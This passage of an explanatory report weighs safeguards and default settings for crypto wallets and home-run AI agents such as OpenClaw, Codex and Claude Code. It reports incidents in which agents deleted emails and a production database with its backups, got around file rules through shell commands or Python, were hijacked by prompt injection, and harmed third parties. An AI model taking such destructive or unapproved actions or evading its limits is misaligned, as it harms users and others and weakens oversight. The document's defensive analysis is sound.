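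Developers of open-weight models use their documentation to assign safety work to whoever deploys the models. OpenAI does this for gpt-oss. Meta's 2025 model card for Llama 4 likewise describes the models as one part of a larger system, to which developers should add guardrails as needed, and Meta offers separate filter models for this purpose. This is reasonable advice for a company with engineers, but Joel may not have read the model card.

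### The case for leaving control with users

The Python Software Foundation, which looks after the Python programming language, objected to the first version of the Cyber Resilience Act in 2023. It feared it could be held liable for any product containing Python code, even though it earned nothing from those products. Volunteers who publish code can't offer the testing, support and insurance that a manufacturer can, and some would stop publishing if the law required them to. EU legislators largely accepted this argument, so the final Act includes the exemption and the lighter duties for stewards.

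The objection is a strong argument against making volunteers pay damages, but a weaker one against expecting them to choose a safe default, which may take them an afternoon. It is also a weak defense for a company that gives software away to win customers.

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist and co-founder of an AI company, made a similar argument about AI models in 2024 when she opposed SB 1047, a California bill on advanced AI. She objected because it would have held a model's original developer responsible along with whoever misused it. She argued that no developer can predict every use, and that the bill would damage open-source AI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

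Her argument is especially strong for open weights. A company can limit its losses from a hosted model by switching it off, but it can't recall a file that thousands of people have copied. If it had to pay for everything they did with the model, its safest choice would be never to release the weights. It is hard to know how many developers would stop releasing them before such a rule takes effect, and much depends on its wording. A law that covered only the model as released would threaten open releases much less than one that also covered every altered copy. But with no liability at all, strangers bear the losses from accidents that neither the developer nor the user has to cover.

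Users have reasons to want control. Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement, has argued since 2010 that people who do their computing on a company's server give that company power over their data and over how the program behaves. Mark Zuckerberg made a more commercial version of the argument in 2024, when he defended Meta's open models partly by saying that organisations want to protect their data and avoid depending on one supplier. Meta benefited from that view, but many people do want such control. Joel chose a local model to keep his documents at home, and a dissident or a doctor may have much stronger reasons than his.

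Renaud (2021) points out in *Envisaging the role of Uncertainty in Acceptance of Cyber De-responsibilization* that a government can take the burden of security back from citizens only if they are willing to accept its support. People who left a hosted chatbot to escape a company's rules could be among the least willing to accept such help.

Most of these reasons support Joel's right to change a setting, and the EU's secure-by-default duty doesn't remove that right. The reasons are strongest when he risks only his own files and time, and much weaker when a setting lets strangers use his agent against other people, such as his aunt. She gains nothing from his independence and had no chance to refuse the risk.

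## Which safeguards still work after the user makes a mistake?

Marta will sometimes lose a phone, and Joel will sometimes approve a bad command. A safeguard can still help them if it relies on something the mistake left intact, such as a second key, a backup the agent can't reach, or a limit enforced by another computer. Wallet designers have built many of these safeguards, and developers are starting to build similar ones for AI agents. Most require the user to trust someone or something new, none can take back a message an agent has already sent, and researchers have tested few of them on ordinary people.

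### Two keys out of three

In the collaborative custody that River describes, the network rejects any payment that isn't signed with at least two of three keys. Marta, for example, might keep one key on her phone and another on a hardware wallet at home, while a company holds the third.

If Marta leaves her phone on a train, she still has key B. She creates a payment that moves everything to a new wallet with three new keys, signs it with B and asks the company to sign with C. She could delay this because B and C still work, but losing either one would then lock her out.

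Now suppose Marta still has her phone, but a burglar copies the seed phrase for B. He can produce only one valid signature, so he can't spend her coins. She signs with A and B and moves the coins to a new wallet.

If both accidents happen in the same week but the burglar only copied the phrase, Marta can still use B, and she and the company can rescue the coins. If he took her only copy, the coins are stuck, because she has no keys left and he and the company have one each.

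Suppose each key faces the same invented risks over ten years as the hiding places in the earlier example, a 5% chance of loss and a 1% chance of theft. The chance of losing at least two of the three keys is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7%, compared with 5% for a single key. The same calculation for theft gives about 0.03%, compared with 1%. The benefit would be smaller if Marta kept two of the keys in the same drawer. The arrangement also creates a new way to fail, because she needs a record of all three public keys to rebuild the wallet, even though she needs only two private keys to sign.

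Some wallets split one key into shares. Each device uses its share to make part of a signature, and the software combines the parts without assembling the whole key. Mangipudi, Desai and colleagues (2023) explain in *Uncovering Impact of Mental Models towards Adoption of Multi-device Crypto-Wallets* that the result looks like an ordinary signature, which hides how the owner has divided the key. A wallet with several separate keys shows which ones signed, which would help the owner identify the culprits if two keyholders conspired. The wallet ZenGo keeps one share on the user's phone and one on the company's server. The company can't spend the user's funds alone, and the user needs a backup to spend them without the company.

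### Recovery through friends, companies and the cloud

On blockchains that run smart contracts, a wallet can let its owner choose "guardians", usually friends or relatives. An owner who loses her phone can install the app on a new one, which creates a new key, and ask her guardians to approve it. For vaults from the wallet maker Argent, a majority of guardians must agree, and the new key takes over after 48 hours.

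Her old key then stops working, so anyone who finds the phone can't take her money if they haven't already. But a majority of guardians could conspire to take her account, or a criminal could trick or threaten them. Safe, another wallet maker, lets the current owners cancel a recovery during the waiting period, but this protects them only if they notice the recovery in time. Becerra Sanchez and colleagues add that a recovery on a public ledger can reveal who the guardians are and that the owner is in trouble.

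Companies can play a similar role. Ledger sells Ledger Recover, a service in which the customer's device splits an encrypted backup into fragments and sends them to separate providers. After a loss, the customer proves their identity, the providers release the fragments, and a new device reassembles them. This helps someone who has lost both the device and the seed phrase, but not someone whose phrase has been copied by a thief, because the service restores the same secret. The customer also has to trust the providers, the device's software and an identity check that an impostor might pass.

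An encrypted cloud backup is simpler. The app scrambles the phrase with a password and uploads it. To restore it on a new phone, Marta downloads the file and enters the password. Someone who breaks into the cloud account gets only the scrambled file, but they can try as many passwords as they like and may find a weak one. If Marta forgets the password, the backup is useless.

### Limits and waiting periods

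A spending limit reduces the damage a thief with a working key can do. Marta could keep $200 in an ordinary wallet and $5,000 in a vault, a wallet that delays every withdrawal. Swambo designed a Bitcoin vault that lets the user, or automated servers called watchtowers, reject a withdrawal during the delay.

Bitcoin has no general rule that restricts where coins may go next, so the vault limits withdrawals with a temporary key. When Marta makes a deposit, her software creates the key, uses it to sign the permitted withdrawal in advance, and then deletes it. Nobody can then sign a different withdrawal, but if a copy of the key survived, whoever had it could bypass the wait. Marta also can't spend the $5,000 in a hurry.

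| Design | Mistake it can survive | When it fails | New trust it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two keys out of three | Loss or theft of one key | A second key goes before she replaces the first | The company signs when she asks |
| Key split between phone and company | Theft of one share | The company closes and she has no backup | The company stays in business |
| Guardians | Loss of the phone | A majority conspire or can't be reached | The guardians' honesty and availability |
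| Fragments held by companies | Loss of both device and phrase | A thief has copied the phrase | Providers and their identity check |
| Encrypted cloud backup | Loss of the phone | She forgets the password | The cloud company and her own password |
| Vault with a delay | Theft of the spending key | Nobody notices the withdrawal in time | Watchtowers that keep running |

### Can people use them?

Sharma, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Custodial!*, tested a wallet that users logged into like an ordinary account. The software computed the private key from a password and a six-digit code on the user's phone whenever it needed the key, so nobody had to store it. If users lost either one, they could regain access through their email.

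The researchers compared this wallet with a custodial wallet and a seed-phrase wallet. They built all three with the same colours, fonts and features, so that only the handling of keys differed. Twenty-seven people, 23 of whom had used wallets before, created an account with each wallet, logged in from another device and recovered access after a pretend loss.

| | Login factors | Custodial | Seed phrase |
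|---|---|---|---|
| Usability score, out of 100 | 87.94 | 84.85 | 60.88 |
| How secure it seemed, out of 5 | 4.17 | 3.00 | 3.41 |

Recovery was 86% faster with the login factors than with the seed phrase, and one participant, who was dyslexic, failed to create the seed-phrase wallet. The trial probably understates the advantage of login factors in real recoveries, because participants had saved their phrases only minutes earlier and didn't have to find a piece of paper after two years. When asked where they kept or would keep a phrase, they mostly named Google and Apple cloud drives, which suggests that many would give up offline storage for convenience.

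At least eight participants doubted that the login wallet was self-custody, because it used email and codes. Their doubts were reasonable, but the bigger problem was the method the wallet used to compute keys. A few months later, *MFKDF* (Scarlata, Backendal and Haller, 2024) described several attacks on that method. One recovers the whole key if an attacker obtains a certain kind of one-time code. The trial wallet used a different kind, so that attack may not apply to it, but the paper also describes ways to bypass login factors or make them much easier to guess.

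In *Wrangling Entropy*, Roberts, Nair and Song (2025) accept that the method lost security with repeated use and propose a replacement. Nair and Song had also worked on the trial, whose participants rated the login wallet as the most secure of the three. People's confidence in a recovery design is therefore a poor guide to its safety.

Mangipudi and colleagues surveyed 357 wallet users about wallets that spread keys or shares across several devices. About half were not at all familiar with such wallets. After watching two short videos that presented them favourably, 54.7% said they would switch if their current provider offered one, and slightly less than 40% said they wouldn't.

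Among those who refused, 38.8% thought a single device was more secure, and 24.8% thought it was simpler. Others feared losing control of their keys, though Mangipudi and colleagues report this figure as 15.6% in one place and 20.8% in another. They treat the fear as a misunderstanding, since a wallet can require the user's own key share for every payment. ZenGo does require it, but Torus, another wallet they discuss, doesn't give users this control, so a cautious person would be right to ask where the key shares are.

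The survey may make these wallets look more acceptable than they are, because saying yes on a questionnaire takes less effort than setting up three devices. The researchers also excluded people who got too many questions about the videos wrong, and those people might have found the wallets hardest to use.

There is even less evidence for most other designs. Becerra Sanchez and colleagues reviewed 77 papers on key recovery and found 56 with working prototypes and 28 with formal proofs, but only three with user studies. One was the trial by Sharma and colleagues. In another, 18 people each gave physical shares of a secret to five contacts and later rebuilt it by collecting enough of them, though coordinating this sometimes took days or weeks. In the third, 20 wallet users recovered a secret after a month by remembering pictures and locations, 18 of them on the first attempt. None of these studies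 included people who were grieving, under threat or racing a thief, although recovery often happens in such conditions.

Becerra Sanchez and colleagues also found that 46 of the 77 designs return the same secret or an equivalent one. Many don't explain what the owner should do next, so someone who recovers after a theft may keep using a key the thief still has.

### An instruction the agent lost

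Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, used OpenClaw to manage her email in February 2026. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to", according to TechBriefly (2026). The agent worked well for weeks on a small test inbox. When she connected it to her main inbox, it deleted more than 200 emails.

Her instruction to wait for approval probably disappeared from the text the model could read. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session gets too long, the agent's software replaces earlier parts with a summary, a step called compaction. LatestLY's *OpenClaw Error* reports that the failure happened during compaction, and Dataconomy reports that the larger inbox triggered a process that removed her safety constraint. If the summary leaves out "wait for my approval", the model has no record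 of the instruction.

Yue then sent the agent messages ordering it to stop, as Krebs on Security (2026) describes. The messages didn't work either, and she had to run to the computer. These accounts all come from her own posts, and one incident can't show how often this happens. But she knew much more about AI safety than Joel does, and she had tested the agent first.

An enforced limit would not have depended on what was still in the model's context. If Yue had given the agent a login that could read email but not delete it, her email provider would have refused every deletion. The limit has to cover the place where the agent can do damage. A sandbox on her computer would probably not have helped, because the emails were in an account she had deliberately opened to the agent.

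### What 290 reports show

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Most came from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report bugs. In total, 158 reports described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack and 83 described a weakness that hadn't yet caused harm.

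In 28 of the 56 reports where the model failed to follow an instruction, compaction had removed the instruction, as seems to have happened to Yue. Zhong and colleagues point out that a better model can't fix this by itself, because it would no longer have the instruction.

User approval contributed to 105 reports. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. Some reports involved both. A request to run a file called "setup.py", for instance, looks routine but doesn't show what the file contains. We can't conclude that automatic approval makes accidents more likely, because nobody knows what share of all sessions used it.

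Many limits outside the model failed too. In 77 reports, a rule covered the agent's built-in file tools but not its shell commands, so an agent that couldn't open a file with those tools could open it from the shell. Other programs blocked commands by name, but an agent that couldn't use the usual delete command could delete the same file with a line of Python. A limit on the file itself is much harder to get around.

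Sandboxes contributed to 41 reports, both by blocking legitimate work and by allowing harmful actions. They blocked ordinary tasks such as building a program, then offered to rerun the command outside the sandbox. Users who saw this offer repeatedly had a reason to turn the sandbox off. Even inside the sandbox, an agent could still delete the project's own files. If Joel gives his agent access to his downloads folder and his tax documents are there, the sandbox won't stop the agent from deleting them.

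Where the outcome was known, 40% of cases were at least partly unrecoverable, 29% took considerable work to repair and 31% were easy to fix. Most users (83%, where this was known) noticed the harm immediately, unlike the wallet owner who discovers a bad backup years later, but noticing quickly didn't help much when the only copy was gone. The true share of users who notice immediately must be lower, because people can't report harm they never notice.

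### Holding changes until the user has seen them

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a filesystem that controls how an agent reads and changes files. Suppose Joel's agent ran on it and tried to tidy his downloads folder.

1. The agent deletes an old PDF. YoloFS records the deletion but leaves the real file alone. The agent sees the folder without the PDF, and Joel's other programs still see it.
2. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files changed. If the agent sees that it has also deleted the tax documents, it can return to the previous snapshot.
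3. If a command tries to open a file that Joel hasn't decided about, such as a file of passwords, YoloFS stops it and asks him. He can answer once or set a rule for that file or folder.
4. At the end, Joel sees a list of all the changes and either accepts or discards them. The agent can't accept its own changes or edit the rules.

The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which an ordinary command did hidden damage, such as a code formatter that also deleted documents. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and prompted the user in the other. With YoloFS, Claude Code detected and undid the damage in eight tasks. In the other three it accepted the changes as normal, including one in which a script copied the source code elsewhere and then deleted the original. The real files were still intact, so a user could have rejected those changes at the end.

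On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it. With YoloFS, it made an average of 0.4 requests to the user per task, down from 0.9. OpenAI's agent Codex also averaged 0.4 using its own sandbox.

These results are promising, but no ordinary users took part. A program stood in for the user and approved every request, so the test measured how many requests people would get, not how well they would answer them. The 11 projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code. A person who has to review 400 changed files might accept them all without reading. Claude Code users reject whole plans much more often than single commands, so there is some reason to hope that a final review would get more attention than 50 separate prompts.

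Undo also changes whether a careful check is worth the effort, because it reduces the size of the harm, which Herley calls H. After a careless approval, Joel might lose ten minutes instead of his only copy of a document. YoloFS runs on Linux, and its developers connected it to three coding agents, but not to OpenClaw. Joel could get part of the benefit by regularly backing up to a drive that he unplugs afterwards.

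### Delays have to cover every route

A backup that the agent can reach may be deleted along with the original. In 2026, a coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a company that handles bookings for car rental businesses. According to an account in the AI Incident Database (2026), PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, said that one request to the hosting company Railway deleted both the database and the backups stored with it in nine seconds.

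Railway's website already had a safeguard that gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion. But the agent used the interface that Railway provides for other programs, where deletion was immediate. Railway recovered the data, and Tom's Hardware reports that the company then extended the 48-hour delay to that interface.

The original arrangement protected people because they click slowly and may notice their error. It did not protect programs, because they can repeat an error hundreds of times in a minute. Even the new delay helps only if someone notices the deletion within two days. An agent that works unattended for a week would need the equivalent of a watchtower, such as an alert to its owner's phone.

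### What nobody can undo

Snapshots and delayed deletion work because someone still has the old copy, but they can't help once information has left the machine. Leaks of secrets made up 17% of the 207 incidents and attacks whose effects Zhong and colleagues analysed. Joel can limit further damage from a leaked password by changing it, but if a stranger has read his tax documents, he can't undo the disclosure.

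Deleting a message may also come too late. If Joel's agent asks his aunt for money, she may have read the message and paid before it is deleted. Some apps let the sender withdraw a message, but the recipient could have copied it first. If the agent pays someone in bitcoin, the payment is also final.

The safeguard therefore has to act before the agent does. Joel can let the agent write drafts but not send them, keep his tax documents out of every folder it can read, and let it shop only with a prepaid card that holds $50. The drafts protect his aunt only if he reads them before sending, but the card limits the agent's spending to $50 even if he isn't paying attention.

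## Which defaults should local AI ship with?

Joel could set up the drafts, the folder limits and the prepaid card himself, but many people never will, so the defaults matter a lot. Good defaults would block access from other machines, let the agent work freely inside one folder, and stop it from sending messages or spending money on its own. Locking everything down can do more harm than a moderate default if enough people respond by turning the protection off.

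### Comparing two defaults

A default protects only the people who keep it. To compare two of them, a developer can estimate:

expected harm = (share who keep the default × harm under it) + (share who switch it off × harm without it)

Harm should include deleted files and stolen money, but also useful work that a setting prevents, such as booking a ride to the airport.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an unprotected agent does 20 units of harm per user each year. A strict default cuts this to 1 unit for users who keep it on, but 40% switch it off because the restrictions annoy them. A moderate default cuts it to 4 units, and only 5% switch it off.

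| | People who keep it | People who switch it off | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict default | 60% × 1 = 0.6 | 40% × 20 = 8.0 | 8.6 |
| Moderate default | 95% × 4 = 3.8 | 5% × 20 = 1.0 | 4.8 |

Almost all the harm in the first row happens to people who no longer have the strict default. If s is the share of people who keep it, the strict default's expected harm is 20 − 19s, which is below 4.8 only when s is above 80%.

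People seem to reject defaults that are too demanding, as most employees did with the 12% pension contribution. Similarly, *Testing the Effect of Defaults on the Thermostat Settings of OECD Employees* found that lowering the default temperature by 1° reduced the settings people chose by more than lowering it by 2° did. The study took place in the offices of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

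A demanding default can still have some effect. Beshears and colleagues describe a website where Italian freelance psychologists chose their pension contributions, subject to a 10% minimum. Raising the pre-selected rate from 10% to 20% raised the average choice from 10.2% to 11.7%, so at most about one in six can have accepted the 20% default. Choi, Laibson and colleagues argue in *Passive Decisions and Potent Defaults* that an extreme default is sometimes best because it makes procrastinators choose for themselves sooner. That could work for a pension, where leaving the default means picking another rate. It is riskier for a sandbox, because the quickest way to leave the default is to turn the sandbox off.

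Claude Code is the closest real case. Until August 2026 it asked before most actions by default, and many users found ways around the prompts. Anthropic found that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands in advance. Many of these rules allowed any Python program to run, which is almost the same as allowing everything. Between 24% and 48% of these users had in effect allowed every command, depending on how one reads Anthropic's percentages.

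Anthropic then made auto mode the default, and its test results allow a rough estimate of the gain. If people bypass the checks in 25% of sessions and refuse 13.6% of dangerous commands in the rest, the old default stops about 10% of those commands (0.75 × 13.6). If auto mode stops 89% in the rest, the total is about 67% (0.75 × 89). Auto mode would still stop as many as the old default if people bypassed it in 88% of sessions. Real use is messier than the tests, and many sessions had broad rules, but the gap is large enough to remain even if these estimates are quite inaccurate.

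### Partial loosening and harm to others

The formula counts everyone who changes a setting as having removed it, but some people only want to loosen it slightly. Suppose the strict default makes it easy to allow access to one extra folder. Of the 40% of users who would have switched the default off, three-quarters now add a folder instead, which raises their harm from 1 to 3, and the rest still switch it off. The expected harm is 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.5, which is lower than the moderate default's 4.8. The ways users can loosen a setting can therefore matter as much as its default.

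Developers also have to consider harm to people who never installed the agent. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) discusses a news report about an assistant that removed another customer from a waiting list while booking gym classes for its user. The user hadn't explicitly approved the removal, and the agent couldn't reverse it.

Counting such harm can reverse the ranking, making a strict default better even if many people turn it off. Suppose the setting controls whom the agent may message. The agent does 10 units of harm to other people under either the moderate default or no protection, and none under the strict default. The strict default now averages 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 30 = 12.6 units of harm, and the moderate one averages 0.95 × 14 + 0.05 × 30 = 14.8.

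### How hard should it be to loosen a setting?

One click is enough to change a setting when the change risks only the owner's files and the owner can undo the result. If Joel's agent needs a second folder, he should be able to give it access and keep working.

A typed confirmation suits changes that let strangers connect or give the agent all permissions at once. Before Joel opens his model to the network, the program could tell him which devices will be able to connect and ask him to type a short phrase. This makes an accidental change less likely, but it won't stop someone who is following a tutorial, because the tutorial can include the phrase. Codex has a start-up option whose name, "dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox", is a clear warning, but people can type "yolo" instead and get the same result.

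An expiry date works even when the user isn't paying attention. If Joel opens a port for a visitor's laptop on Saturday, the port can close automatically on Sunday. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) cites the Unix command sudo, which gives a user extra rights for a particular task but not permanently. Android also lets people grant some permissions "only this time", and it removes permissions from apps that nobody has opened for months.

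People also need a way to reverse their choices. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and found only six that clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. They also tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, they found no way within the app to revoke a session's permission to delete files in a folder. A new session started without the permission, but the old one still had it if the user returned to it.

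### Recommended defaults

The last column shows how strong the evidence is for each proposal. "Good" means data from many users or a large test of a similar setting, "fair" means smaller studies or experience with other products, and "weak" means mostly expert advice or reasoning. No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned different defaults to people who run AI at home, so even the proposals graded "good" are quite uncertain. The time limits are suggestions.

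| Setting | Default | Reason | To loosen it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network address | Loopback | Few people need outside access on the first day | Typed confirmation, with a login already on | Fair |
| Login | On, with a random password that the program creates | It takes the user almost no effort | Typed confirmation, and only on loopback | Fair |
| Container images | Port open only to the same computer, login required | People copy the start command unchanged | Edit the command; the login stays on | Fair |
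| File access | One folder that the user picks, with undo | Users know which files a job needs | One click per folder; typed confirmation for the whole disk | Fair |
| Running commands | No prompts inside a sandbox; review of anything outside it | People answer frequent prompts badly | One click for one command; wider access ends with the session | Good for coding, weak elsewhere |
| Sending and spending | Drafts only, no payments | Other people may bear harm that nobody can undo | One click per message; named recipients or a spending cap for 30 days | Weak |
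| Content filters | Screen incoming text; filter conversations only in shared or children's profiles | Adults remove filters that block lawful requests | One click by the owner | Weak |
| Updates | Security fixes install themselves; looser settings need consent | A software flaw can defeat the other settings | One click to postpone for two weeks | Fair |
| Logs | Keep a record of actions on the machine for 30 days and send it nowhere | The owner may need to find out what happened | One click to shorten; typed confirmation to share | Weak |
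| Children's profile | No commands, sending or spending; conversation filter on | A child can't be expected to judge the risk | Parent's password, for one day | Weak |

For a container, the official start command should open the port only on the computer's loopback address, so that anyone who copies the command gets a private server. But no address setting will protect everyone. *ASTELD* (2026) cites reports that more than 500,000 OpenClaw installations were exposed to the internet in late March 2026, over 15,000 of them directly exploitable through known flaws. It attributes the exposure to container mistakes, cloud servers and deliberate choices. The counts are second-hand, and many of these installations may have required a password, but they are still a good reason to require a login whatever address the program listens on.

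For files and commands, limiting where the agent can act is better than repeatedly asking the user for permission. Joel's agent could rename and sort everything in his downloads folder without asking, while an undo record keeps the originals. It would ask only before acting outside the folder. If nobody answered, it would not take the action.

Many tasks need the internet, so Joel may soon turn off a sandbox that has no connection. The chip maker NVIDIA offers NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw in a sandbox with a list of approved destinations. According to NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?* (2026), the operator has to approve any others. This is a sensible compromise, but the starting list includes Telegram and GitHub, where an attacker can have an account. The agent could still send Joel's tax documents to an approved destination,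 so it shouldn't be able to read them unless the task requires it.

Sending messages needs a stricter default than file work because an undo record can restore files but can't unsend a message. OpenClaw's current default is looser. An agent with its messaging tool can send messages across conversations and chat services unless the owner restricts it.

A better default would let the agent talk freely to Joel, only draft messages to everyone else, and offer a standing permission limited to a named person. In the small ConLeash experiment, people granted lasting permissions much more readily when they could limit them in this way.

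There is little evidence on filters for home agents. The closest evidence is a test of 72 prompt-injection attacks, each tried ten times, that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19% of the time with full access and 5.8% of the time with automatic review. Full access also removes the sandbox, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the review. Attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded 0.09% of the time even without extra safeguards, which left little for a filter to stop. Joel's small model is probably easier to fool, so screening the emails and web pages it reads is worth a few false alarms.

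Automatic updates matter because some flaws don't depend on the user's settings. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) describes a flaw where clicking a malicious link made OpenClaw open a connection without asking the user. Joel couldn't have fixed that by choosing a different folder. But automatic updates shouldn't also loosen his settings, as OpenClaw's April release could. When Anthropic changed Claude Code's default, it planned to ask users who had chosen another mode whether they wanted to switch, and to keep their setting if they declined.

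A log of everything an agent does is useful after an accident, but a thief could read it too. It should therefore stay on the machine, leave out passwords and expire.

The nearest published example of default settings for children is OpenClaw's "family" profile, which lets the agent read files in a sandbox but not change them, run commands or use the browser. The profile doesn't limit what the agent talks about, so a child would also need a conversation filter. The child should have a separate account on the computer, because anyone with the administrator's password can undo these restrictions.

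### How current tools compare

OpenClaw's *Hardened baselines* offers two configurations to copy. The "secure baseline" keeps the gateway on loopback with a login, requires strangers to pair before they can write to the agent, and limits the agent to answering in groups only when someone mentions it. It doesn't change the rules on commands, so the agent still runs them without asking the owner. The "hardened baseline" blocks commands and file tools altogether and separates conversations with different people.

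| Configuration | Commands | Changes to files | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw default | Run without asking | Allowed | Off |
| OpenClaw secure baseline | Run without asking | Allowed | Off |
| OpenClaw hardened baseline | Blocked | Blocked | Off |
| Codex default | Run inside the sandbox, without internet access | Allowed in the working folder | On |
| Claude Code default | A second model reviews risky ones | A second model reviews risky ones | Optional |

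The hardened baseline suits an agent that only chats, but Joel couldn't use it to tidy his downloads folder. He would have to re-enable tools one at a time or go back to the default, and going back is easier. OpenClaw doesn't publish a configuration between the two that lets an agent edit one folder inside a sandbox, although an owner can build one.

Codex's defaults are the closest to those proposed here. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the agent can edit files and run commands in the working folder, but has to ask before it edits files elsewhere or uses the internet. By default, it searches a stored index of the web, which reduces its exposure to newly planted instructions. Codex also checks whether the folder has version control, which lets the user restore earlier versions of files, and recommends read-only access if it doesn't. That recommendation would suit Joel,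 whose downloads folder has no version control.

Official advice is similar, though it is written mostly for organisations. ASD's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) recommends starting with limited access and widening it gradually, logging by default, and preventing agents from writing to their own logs. It also tells developers to make agents stop and consult a person when the agents are uncertain. This safeguard is harder to apply at home, where the person may approve requests without reading them. New Business recommends giving agents the least access they need for the shortest time, and refers to ETSI EN 304 223, a European standard with baseline security requirements for AI systems.

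### What to ask during setup

Some settings have no good default because people need different things. Joel's agent needs access to his downloads folder, and his sister's might need access to her recipes. A setup program can make them choose by leaving the setting blank and requiring an answer before setup continues.

*Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi and colleagues, 2009) studied this approach in a pension plan. Requiring new employees to choose whether to enrol raised initial enrolment by 28 percentage points compared with leaving them to sign up on their own. The paper's model favours a forced choice when people tend to procrastinate and want very different things, but a default when they lack the knowledge to choose well. By that test, the software should make Joel pick a folder but use a default network address.

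Setup is also when many people already think about access. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) found that OpenClaw users decided at installation, rather than during tasks, what the agent could access. One user ran the agent on a rented server to keep it away from their files.

For most homes, setup would only need to ask which folder the agent may use and who else will talk to it. If a child will, the program can create the children's profile. More questions would probably get worse answers, since people want to finish and try the agent. Some people will choose the whole disk, so that choice needs a typed confirmation.

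Separate profiles for beginners and experts are a good idea, but the program shouldn't ask people which they are. In the wallet survey, investors who felt capable had lost more keys to theft than self-described novices. Labels such as "read and draft", "edit one folder" and "custom" describe the access rather than the user's skill. Experts can also work within limits. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes the company's own configuration, which requires Codex to operate inside a sandbox and automatically adds a folder for development work.

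### Will people get around the defaults?

Some users will disable a strict default completely, and the expected-harm formula already includes them. The risk of this is high for settings that interrupt work and low for a login that the program creates and remembers. Designers can reduce it by offering a narrow exception before a broad one. When a command fails because the sandbox blocks a folder, the message should offer access to that folder, not a switch that turns off the whole sandbox. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes a version of this in Claude Code. A user who is tired of approving shell commands can choose "Yes, and switch to auto mode" from the prompt, which has a model review the commands instead of removing review.

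Makers of free tools have a different worry, that most people will choose an agent that works in five minutes over a safer one that takes an hour. But many protections add no work for the user, such as the login that OpenClaw creates automatically and the sandbox that Codex turns on by default.

Other protections, such as a reviewing model, do add to the computing bill. Anthropic stopped charging Claude Code users for the review when it changed the default. A volunteer project can't cover that cost, and Joel's laptop may not have enough memory for a second model. Small projects should rely on the sandbox and undo, which are cheaper to run. Competition will still favour loose settings where the harm falls on people other than the user, and makers may not tighten those settings until the law requires it.

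Anyone can also publish a copy of an open-source agent with the protections removed, and users who move to it have also switched the default off. In the earlier example, the strict default with easy exceptions scored 3.5 and the moderate one 4.8. The strict default would lose its advantage if it drove more than about 8% of users to an unprotected copy (0.92 × 3.5 + 0.08 × 20 ≈ 4.8). This risk is a reason to avoid needless restrictions, but not to drop the defaults for everyone who stays.

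Copies can have serious weaknesses whatever their makers intended. In *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026), 113 of 205 attacks on a variant called QClaw succeeded, including 80% of attempts to send data out. Limits are most likely to survive copying when someone else enforces them, as with an email account that can't send or a card with $50 on it.

### Decisions no user should have to make

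Local AI software should generate the agent's password, so that users don't have to invent one or know that a blank one is dangerous. If the safety check crashes, the software should always block the action without asking the user to decide. Codex and Claude Code both block an action if their automatic reviewer fails to give a verdict.

Users also shouldn't have to decide whether a downloaded project may loosen their settings. Claude Code ignores an instruction in a project's shared settings file to bypass permission checks, so a stranger who writes the project can't make that choice for the person who opens it. Users shouldn't have to decide whether to protect folders that hold passwords and login keys, either. OpenClaw keeps many of these folders out of its sandbox, and the owner can't disable the list of blocked folders, but this doesn't protect the many people whose sandbox is off.

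An agent should never be able to widen its own permissions. OpenClaw's built-in settings tool won't change the rules on commands, but an agent that can run any command on the computer could probably edit the settings file directly. Codex prevents this inside a project by making its own settings folder read-only, even when the agent can write to everything around it. Someone who wants to remove these protections can still edit the source code, but Joel should never be asked about them during setup or given a switch he might press by accident.
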